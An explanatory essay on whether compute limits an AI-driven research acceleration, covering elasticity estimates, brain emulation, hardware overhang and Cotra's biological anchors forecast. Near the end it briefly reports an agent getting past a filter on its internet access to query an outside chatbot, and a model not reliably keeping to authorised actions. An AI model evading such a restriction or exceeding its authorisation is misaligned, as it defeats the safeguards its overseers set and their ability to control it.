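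A developer that can buy research labour this way no longer has to wait for people to finish their doctorates or leave a rival. It needs chips instead, and every chip that runs an agent could be running an experiment or serving a customer. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, and Cunningham and colleagues think spending on such agents is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The share can't keep growing that fast for long without displacing other uses of research compute. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as others ease.

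Chips move easily between these uses. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its newest model, Astra, for security reasons. The following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

If AI agents take a tenth of the compute that would have gone to experiments, they must make the other nine tenths at least 11% more productive to break even. Anthropic is betting that they will do much better. It calls using each Claude model to build the next one "closing the loop" and says this has produced methods that train and run models on less compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this as the company's core business plan.

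The change also makes company accounts harder to interpret. A researcher's pay counts as labour, but when an agent does the same work, the cost counts as compute. Compute's share of the budget can then rise simply because the company has moved work from researchers to agents.

### A production function for research

The value of extra labour depends on whether it can make up for a lack of experiments. A researcher with more time can design a better experiment or get the answer from a smaller one. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it at the larger size takes compute.

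Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu formalise this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields:

speed of improvement = constant × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Research effort combines compute for experiments, K, with labour, L:

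research effort = [g × K^((s−1)/s) + (1−g) × L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here *g* is the weight on compute and *s* is the elasticity of substitution from the first section. Once an AI system can do everything a human researcher does, labour becomes the number of people plus the number of AI copies the lab can run. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, which then find better algorithms.

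Whitfill and Wu ask whether this loop could produce explosive growth, meaning ever-faster improvement, with no new hardware. If *s* is above 1, growth could be explosive if φ + λ exceeds 1, which they consider possible given the mixed evidence from other fields. If *s* is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort however many copies the lab runs. Growth could then be explosive only if φ were above 1, but then human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. They find that implausible, so the answer depends largely on *s*.

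Other models make different assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets *s* to 1 and gives labour an exponent of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. That is probably too high for AI, since Cottier and colleagues found a staff share of 29% to 49%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. It distinguishes gains in efficiency, which get more AI research out of each chip, from gains in capability, which shrink the set of human-only tasks. The tasks are complements, so the human-only tasks limit overall progress and efficiency gains alone eventually bring little. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it describes when AI can replace researchers but not whether the AI would have enough compute to run its experiments.

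### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated *s* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. They have 27 observations, although the years they list for the four companies add up to 25.

With compute as the input, the estimate of *s* was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used to train its leading models. They did this because a test that is useful for GPT-2 may reveal little about GPT-4, so experiments have to grow with the models. With this input, the estimate of *s* was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values,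 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

An invented example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose that over several years the price of calculation falls tenfold, wages stay the same, compute per researcher rises 100-fold and the leading model grows 1,000-fold. If the input is measured in calculation, its price falls tenfold and its quantity rises 100-fold, so *s* is 2. But a near-frontier experiment now needs 1,000 times as much calculation at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much, and each researcher can run only a tenth as many. If the input is measured in these experiments, its price rises 100-fold and its quantity falls tenfold, so *s* is 0.5. Spending on compute per researcher rises tenfold either way, but the first measure shows companies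 spending more on an input that has become cheaper, while the second shows them spending more on one that has become more expensive, because they can't do without it.

| Version of the estimate | *s*, with compute as the input | *s*, with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
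| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and labour complements. The finding that they are substitutes therefore depends on how one calculates the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu also note that accounting for the size of the leading models changed the estimate greatly, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

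This seems to favour the second answer, but the data behind it are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact ratio doesn't matter as long as it never changed. But a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second version estimates the effect of an input that is fixed by assumption. They concede that this estimate could be "badly wrong". Their staff figures also include people who don't do research.

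A developer could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more compute, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Ten times the labour

Suppose compute for experiments makes up 60% of a lab's research spending and labour 40%, roughly in line with the estimates for GPT-4 and Anthropic. If the lab spends its money well, these shares are also the weights in the formula. The table shows how research effort, starting from 1, changes as labour becomes more plentiful. In the last column, the lab runs the new labour on chips taken from experiments.

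| *s* | Labour × 10, same experiments | Labour × 100, same experiments | Labour × 10, half the compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 2.58 (compute) | 3.7 | 26 | 3.2 |

With *s* at 2.58, ten times the labour makes research effort 3.7 times as large, and a hundred times the labour makes it 26 times as large. With *s* at zero, neither increase has any effect. Even at 0.5, research effort can never rise by more than two thirds, however much labour is added, and a lab that moves half of its compute from experiments to running agents ends up with less research than before. If researchers duplicate each other's work, progress would rise by less than research effort in every row where effort rises. With λ at 0.5, for example, making research effort 3.7 times as large would make progress only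 1.9 times as fast.

Labs make the trade in the last column voluntarily, so their choices are evidence of its value. OpenAI would hardly have given its coding agents 100 times as large a share of research compute if they contributed nothing, which counts against an elasticity of exactly zero. But the agents' share started near zero, and they probably took on the most suitable work first, so this increase is weak evidence of what the next tenfold increase would bring.

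### Whether the loop sustains itself

The question for Cunningham and colleagues is whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. Full automation of research wouldn't guarantee it, because ideas might get harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

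Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% for a full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

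The actual productivity gain appears to have been smaller than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies from that time found no clear benefit from AI in engineering, and one found that it slowed programmers down. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

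Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people's impressions of their own work. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. A lab's total research effort also rises by less than its staff's productivity, because staff are only one input to research.

But the 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9%. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 2024 estimate that covers only bulk training. If the figure is instead tenfold, Epoch AI's guess for the whole process, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%. That is below the 9%, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. Faster growth in research effort, which the boom in coding agents makes likely, would raise the threshold again. The 9% is also an average over more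 than a year in which the tools improved a great deal, so the latest models may add more per point. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and conclude that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

An acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose AI is good at improving the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip, but poor at designing new kinds of model. If those programs already reach half of the chip's peak speed, perfecting them can at most double their speed. Further progress would then depend on designing new kinds of model, where AI helps little. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI improves fastest where a program can easily check the result. A lab might also get much better at AI research without its models improving as much at work in the wider economy.

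A shortage of hardware could stop the loop even if agents found excellent ideas. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of the best methods work well only in large training runs. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, a better algorithm is useless until the developer has the compute to exploit it, so capability stops improving when the supply of compute stops growing. Past results may exaggerate this problem, though, because researchers expected ever more compute and had little reason to look for methods that work well without it. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods.

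Developers are also adding hardware. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips to run experiments, agents and training. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and find that it can sustain an acceleration even when the research loop is too weak to do so alone. This revenue loop is slower, because manufacturing chips and building data centres takes time. It can also meet local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

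## Brain emulation and the argument about surplus hardware

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to build a mind in software without first understanding intelligence. Researchers would scan a particular brain, turn the scan into a working model and run the model on a computer. Hardware improves whether or not anyone works on emulation, while progress in scanning and neuroscience depends on a few specialists. The first emulations will be rare and expensive if hardware is the last of the three to become good enough, but many could run at once if it is ready long before the others.

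### Scanning, modelling and hardware

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, lists three requirements for emulating a brain. The first is a scan of the whole brain detailed enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50 nanometres across. The second is a way to turn the scan into a model by tracing each neuron, finding its connections and estimating how strongly each connection acts. The third is a computer with enough memory and speed to run the model.

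An emulation has to reproduce what happens inside the brain as well as the resulting behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

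Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that the builders of a brain emulation need to know only the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, not why any piece of the brain is organised as it is. The computing required depends on how small the parts are.

| What the model tracks | Memory, terabytes | FLOP per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
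| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| Each neuron's firing and each connection | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Voltages and currents in parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| The same, plus concentrations of chemicals | 1 million | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| Single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

The years account only for processing power. The earlier date in each row comes from extending the price trend for supercomputers, and the later date comes from extending the slower trend for ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion could start 11 to 19 years sooner. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected the right level to be in one of the three middle rows.

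Computing power and understanding of the brain can partly substitute for each other. A coarse model needs less calculation, but its builders have to know which details they can safely omit. A team that doesn't know can copy the brain in finer detail instead, though going from the second row to the third takes 10,000 times as much calculation and a more informative scan.

Hardware has come roughly as far as the slower trend predicted. Running the second row's model in real time would take about 2,500 H100s at 40% of their peak, which cost $66 million in 2025. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the price will fall to $1 million around 2036. Memory is further behind. Holding 8,000 terabytes would take about 28,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that memory and the links between chips now limit large simulations more than processing power does. The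 third row's model would need 25 million H100s, more than all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2025.

### The price of a brain map

To map a brain, researchers preserve it after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces the neurons through them, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map, which covered the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, cost $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, largely because AI took over much of the tracing.

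At $100 per neuron, mapping the human brain's 100 billion neurons would cost $10 trillion. The true cost is probably higher, because mammals' neurons are large and intricately branched, and correcting errors in the tracing is still a bottleneck. Since the worm map of 1986, the number of neurons mapped per dollar has grown by about 14% a year. At that rate, the cost of a human map would take 70 years to fall to $1 billion. This trend is unreliable because it rests on two data points from very different animals, and progress has probably been faster since AI began to do the tracing. But over the same four decades, calculation per dollar improved more than three-million-fold, while mapping per dollar improved only 165-fold.

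By late 2025 researchers had complete maps of several adult fruit fly brains and were correcting maps of whole larval zebrafish brains. The images for even a small mammal's brain can fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its connections. It also keeps chemical labels that electron microscopes miss, and tagging neurons with molecular barcodes could reduce how much people have to correct by hand.

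A map doesn't show how the neurons behave, so researchers also have to record a living brain. No method yet captures every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal. Recordings and a map from the same individual are extremely rare. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

The worm C. elegans is the clearest evidence that hardware is not holding back brain emulation. Any laptop has enough computing power for its 302 neurons, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation. Models based on the worm's wiring now reproduce some of its behaviour, but nobody has yet produced a validated emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to be the most likely obstacles to large emulations. The main obstacle now seems to be not knowing what to simulate.

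That matters because money speeds up some of the three requirements more than others. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that extra funding can readily buy more microscopes or computers but does much less to fill gaps in neuroscience. If investors arrive only after researchers have filled those gaps, a small demonstration could quickly grow into a large industry.

### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

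Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, applied similar reasoning to AI in general. A singularity, in this sense, is a burst of very rapid progress that begins when AI systems can do the work of improving AI. They started from an argument that several well-known researchers had made:

1. Within several decades, computers with more processing power than a human brain will be cheap.
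2. Once they are cheap, people will probably develop human-level AI software within about two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Critics usually attack the second step, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. According to a summary of his talk *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg partly agrees with them. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable improvement in AI. Sandberg suggests that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must wait for earlier results. If so, 10,000 people working for a year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten years.

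Once the software exists, more hardware lets its owner run the AI faster, make it larger or run more copies. If hardware was the last obstacle, the first system will need nearly the largest computer its builders can afford. They will have little left for copies, and further growth will have to wait for better or cheaper machines. If software was the last obstacle, hardware will have kept improving long after it was good enough, and many copies can run immediately. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as this second situation, in which enough hardware for many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is developed.

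Sandberg concludes that people should expect a gradual takeoff if they expect the software soon, and a sudden one if they expect it late. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and gradual. He worries most about the late case, since a breakthrough after decades of disappointment would leave little time to make the systems safe and would reward whoever moved first. As a remedy, he considers speeding up brain emulation so that it arrives while hardware is still scarce. He admits this would backfire if neuroscience turned out to be the slow part, because emulations would then have surplus hardware too.

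### A tenfold surplus

Suppose a human-level system needs a $1 billion computer, and $1 billion is the most any project can spend. If the software is ready when such a computer first becomes available, a project can run one copy. Ten copies would cost $10 billion, so the project would have to wait for prices to fall to a tenth, which takes just under six years if computing power per dollar grows 49% a year.

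If the software takes those six years longer to develop, the same $1 billion runs ten copies on the first day. If the software can spread its work over more chips, the project could instead run one copy up to ten times as fast and finish a ten-month task in as little as a month. Salamon (2011) emphasises this gain in speed, which biological brains cannot match. A hardware surplus would also let more groups use the technology, since a rival would need only $100 million to run a copy.

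Whether such a surplus already exists depends on how much calculation a brain does. AI Impacts estimated this at 1 × 10^16 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP per second. It also estimated that a computer lasting three years could cost up to $2.6 million without being more expensive than a person paid $100 an hour. At 2025 prices, enough H100s to match the low estimate of the brain's speed would cost about a tenth of that limit, and enough to match the high estimate would cost more than three times the limit. Both comparisons use the chip's peak speed and assume software as efficient as the brain.

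The argument is weaker where it treats more hardware as proportionally more intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad objects, according to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess, weather prediction and similar tasks. That is a good reason to doubt that a tenfold larger system would be ten times as clever. It matters less for ten separate copies, which could answer ten times as many customers' questions. Copies doing research would gain less if they had to share a fixed supply of experiments. With an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, even unlimited automated researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

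### Training uses the hardware first

In Shulman and Sandberg's second case, the search for software happens while hardware accumulates elsewhere. Developers of language models instead use the hardware to find the software, through experiments and training. A commenter quoted in *The first AI probably won’t be very smart* therefore expects the first human-level system to need all the processing power its builders have, leaving none to speed it up.

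This is right about developing a model but not about what happens afterwards, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. Training on one token takes roughly three times as much calculation as producing one, since training also involves working out how to adjust the model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same chips could in principle produce 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 million a second. That is enough to run roughly 390,000 copies of the model, each writing ten words (about 13 tokens) a second.

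*Counting AGIs* quotes both a similar estimate of 300,000 copies for GPT-4, and Dario Amodei's prediction that the computers used to train a powerful future model could run millions of copies of it. The real number would depend on the task and often be lower, because chips that generate text spend much of their time idle while data loads from memory.

Memory is therefore a better basis for an estimate. All the copies on a group of chips can share one set of the model's weights, but each copy needs its own memory for the text it is working on. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the high-bandwidth memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time, or billions if they used efficient open models. That is not an estimate of how many human workers they could replace. To run that many agents, owners would have to take chips away from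 training and other work.

The same kind of hardware would run far fewer emulations. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had enough processing power for only about 5,000 to 6,000 real-time emulations at the level of neurons and connections, and enough memory for even fewer.

Better software can also create a surplus after the first system appears, since it needs no new factories, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out. Something similar is already happening with agents, which need less computing power to run than they did. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the world's chips had grown 2.6-fold. The remaining 1.8-fold gain came from running more agents on each unit of computing power. If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, a world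 that can run one copy of a system could run ten about a year and a half later.

### Surplus hardware that is already busy

In 2010 it was natural to imagine the surplus as machines people had bought for other purposes. Now few good chips are likely to sit idle until someone invents a use for them, because AI companies order chips more than a year ahead and still run short. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

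Companies can still reassign chips that are in use, however, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra. A company with a much more valuable system could move its own chips to it at once and outbid other companies for theirs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its compute. The forecast assumes large efficiency gains first, but it shows why a chip shortage today doesn't rule out a huge number of copies later.

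The critics' best point is that the surplus chips would already be running similar systems. A surplus causes a sudden jump only if the new system can do valuable work that the previous one could not. Frontier developers release models every few months, and customers use each one for whatever it can do. The first human-level system would probably replace millions of copies of a slightly weaker one, so its arrival would add less useful work than the number of copies suggests. The jump could still be large if the weaker model needed constant human help and the new one didn't.

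Brain emulation fits Shulman and Sandberg's argument better. It needs no training run that would use up the hardware, and a partly working emulation of a human brain might greatly interest scientists but could not do a job. A working emulation could be copied without further scanning. If scanning and neuroscience keep improving more slowly than chips, the first working human emulation could arrive when there is enough hardware to run many copies and no earlier version is already doing the work.

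## A timeline forecast built from hardware prices: Cotra's biological anchors

Shulman and Sandberg examined an argument that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, but that argument linked the date to hardware prices only loosely. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, quantified this link. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when somebody will be able to pay for it. By "transformative" she meant a system that could do almost everything people do in remote jobs, especially scientific research.

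### How much computation

Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used biology to guess the cost. Each of her guesses, or anchors, is an amount of computation that some natural process used to produce human intelligence, or that a machine modelled on the brain might need. One anchor counts the calculations in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. Those with the most weight assume a neural network that calculates about as fast as a brain, and estimate how long it would have to train:

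training compute = FLOP per second of experience × number of lessons × seconds of experience per lesson

A lesson can be as short as guessing the next word, or it can be a long task that the model must finish before it gets any feedback. Cotra called this length the horizon. Her median estimate for training was 22 trillion lessons, according to a comment on her later post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. If the model does 10^16 FLOP per second, training takes 2 × 10^29 FLOP with one-second lessons, 8 × 10^32 with one-hour lessons and about 10^35 with five-day lessons.

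Cotra put 90% of her confidence in the anchors and 10% in the possibility that all of them were far too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the gap as twelve orders of magnitude in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, so the target would be near 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods.

### From a cost to a date

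Three trends then determine when a developer can afford the training run:

affordable compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

The algorithmic gain is the number of FLOP a developer would have needed in 2020 to achieve what one FLOP achieves in a given year. Cotra started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar and expected that figure to double every two and a half years. She expected methods to improve by about 30% a year.

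*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares Cotra's numbers, including her spending forecast, with other people's. She forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $20 million in 2020 and $1 billion in 2025, and that the cost would then double every two years until 2040. After that, growth would slow until spending reached 1% of the largest national economy's GDP, which she assumed would grow 3% a year.

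For 2025, the calculation is:

$1 billion × (4 × 10^17) × 3.7 = 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP

The table continues it, assuming an American GDP of $21 trillion in 2020 and spending that reaches the 1% limit in the early 2040s.

| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic gain | Affordable compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20 million | 10^17 | 1 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 3.7 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
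| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 190 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2047 | $466 billion | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1,190 | 10^35 |

This simplified version reaches the target in 2047. Cotra's full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten. Her median is later partly because she allowed for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

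### How the trends turned out

Cotra's hardware forecast was good. At the late-November 2026 rent of $2.95 an hour, an H100 delivers 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, close to the 5.3 × 10^17 that her trend gives for 2026. A year earlier, before rents rose, it delivered about twice her forecast. In her two-year update, she concluded that her starting point had been almost ten times too low. That correction made the forecast worse when judged by rents, though a company that owns its chips pays less per FLOP than one that rents.

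Spending on a single training run grew quickly, but more slowly than Cotra expected. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, and extending their trend gives about $700 million for the most expensive run in mid-2026, half of Cotra's figure for that year. Other forecasters did much worse. In the summer of 2022, the typical participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risks expected the most expensive run of 2030 to cost $100 million, according to comments on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*.

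Her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't tune their methods to a system that didn't exist yet, as they could to a narrow test. Alexander compares her 30% a year with an estimate of 200%, or threefold growth, based on Epoch AI's data. He attributes the difference to AlexNet being an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this trend than on any other part of the model.

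The size of the error is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, but the error matters more than anything else in the calculation except the target. The next table changes only her figure for algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic gain per year | 10^35 FLOP becomes affordable in |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 2047 |
| 2-fold | 2037 |
| 3-fold | 2033 |
| 10-fold | 2028 |

Cheaper computation accounts for about 30% of the growth in the first row, measured in orders of magnitude, and only about 15% in the third. The forecast therefore depended more on how much developers would spend and how fast their methods would improve than on hardware prices.

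More elaborate versions of the model give similar results. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander reports that the date moved to 2030 when John Crox put Epoch AI's newer data into Davidson's model in 2025. Combining Cotra's compute target with the tournament's forecasts for the three trends gives a much later median of about 2090.

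Such a sensitive model should give a wide range of dates, and Cotra's range was arguably too narrow. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using single values for important trends, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, instead of ranges.

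In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040, mainly because she had come to think that automating most AI research would be enough to transform the world soon afterwards, and that a model might learn to do this research from short training tasks. Both changes lowered her estimate of the compute needed, rather than assuming faster trends.

### Is compute the right quantity?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, rejected the whole method. He thought brains and computer programs use computation so differently that you can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He also expected researchers to discover a new approach that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Similarly, before people knew how to build an aeroplane, no one could have predicted the date of the first flight from the trend in engine prices.

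Cotra's model did leave some room for this. She gave an 80% chance that 2020 methods, with a large but achievable increase in computation, could produce a transformative system. In the discussion of her two-year update, she replied to a reader who thought the ability to automate AI research might appear all at once. She answered that coding models already did a little of a researcher's work and that later ones would do more and more of it. She thought the change could be rapid but would be visible along the way.

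The evidence since then supports Cotra on this point. Developers have improved their models mostly by using more computation and better versions of known methods. Alexander finds only one notable exception since her report, in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. This makes a forecast based on training runs less reliable, because developers can now also improve results by using more computation on each answer. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late.

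Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, objected that the model mostly restated its assumption that Moore's Law would continue, since enough decades of falling hardware prices would make even the most expensive anchor affordable. The criticism is fair for the model's later dates, but it matters less if the target is within reach by the early 2030s, when cheaper hardware will have contributed relatively little.

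### Data, teaching and safety

The model includes the cost of the computation for each lesson but leaves out the cost of creating the lesson. In 2022 a commenter on the two-year update compared Cotra's 22 trillion lessons with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text. Epoch AI's later estimate of about 300 trillion tokens would be enough if each lesson were one token. But a five-day lesson is a task that somebody has to design and grade. At $200 each, the low end of current prices for practice tasks, 22 trillion of them would cost $4.4 quadrillion, twice the highest estimate of what it would cost to buy everything that everyone knows.

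Developers have avoided that expense by training models mostly on text and then on far fewer tasks. This has worked better than you would expect from the anchors with long lessons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. The model could complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, though the plausible range for that task length is 5 to 66 hours.

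Alexander takes METR's results as evidence against the anchor with the shortest horizon, since models can already do tasks that take seconds and are still not transformative. But METR measures how long a task a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model has to work before it learns something. A model trained mostly on very short horizons can now do a day's work, so transformative AI may take well below 10^35 FLOP to train.

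One commenter on the *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that the model can accommodate a shortage of data. Someone who considers data the bottleneck can set a higher compute target and lower it as data improves. The arithmetic works, but the forecast date then depends on a guess about data that has no basis in hardware prices. Elicitation raises the same problem, since Cotra's formula could count the gain from InstructGPT's contractors only as algorithmic progress.

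The model also has no term for the time a developer needs to make a system safe enough to train or release. Cotra said she had not tried to account for events that might halt AI research. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company said it would also pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

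OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had already built the model, so cheaper chips would not have sped up its release.

A pause of a few weeks hardly affects a forecast measured in decades, and other developers can continue in the meantime. Longer delays are possible if the safety problems get harder or governments intervene. A commenter on Cotra's update pointed out that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no interference would look poor in hindsight. Governments have tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning, though others in the discussion doubted that they would act on AI in time.

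### When spending cannot outgrow the economy

Developers cannot keep multiplying their spending indefinitely. If current trends continued, the cost of training frontier models would exceed world GDP by 2040, according to MIT FutureTech. Total spending would reach its limits sooner. Spending on AI chips grew about 2.7-fold a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, when it reached an annual rate of $240 billion. If it kept growing at that pace, it would pass a tenth of world GDP around the end of 2029.

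When spending stops growing, only cheaper hardware can increase the size of a training run. Compute for the largest runs has recently grown about 3.6-fold a year, fast enough for a 2,000-fold increase in six years. Hardware has improved about 1.4-fold a year since 2012, and at that rate the same increase would take almost 23 years. *Slowdown After 2028* makes this argument and concludes that repeating this decade's growth in bulk training would take until about 2050, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029.

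Construction time, as well as money, limits how fast compute can grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build. Meta's Hyperion data centre, for example, takes four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two.

People have predicted a spending limit before. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 post, discusses a trend in which the compute used by the largest projects doubled every three and a half months, or grew almost 11-fold a year. Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that rising costs would end the trend within a few years. He was right that the pace couldn't last. By the post's calculation, staying on trend would have taken a $700 million project by late 2019, and developers reached that level only around 2026. But growth slowed only to four- or fivefold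 a year, which was still faster than hardware improved.

MIT FutureTech describes three possible futures:

- Transformative AI needs only a few more orders of magnitude of computation, and developers reach it with a final burst of spending before investors lose patience.
- It needs more than that, and spending slows to match what AI earns. Those earnings still pay for faster progress than better hardware alone would bring.
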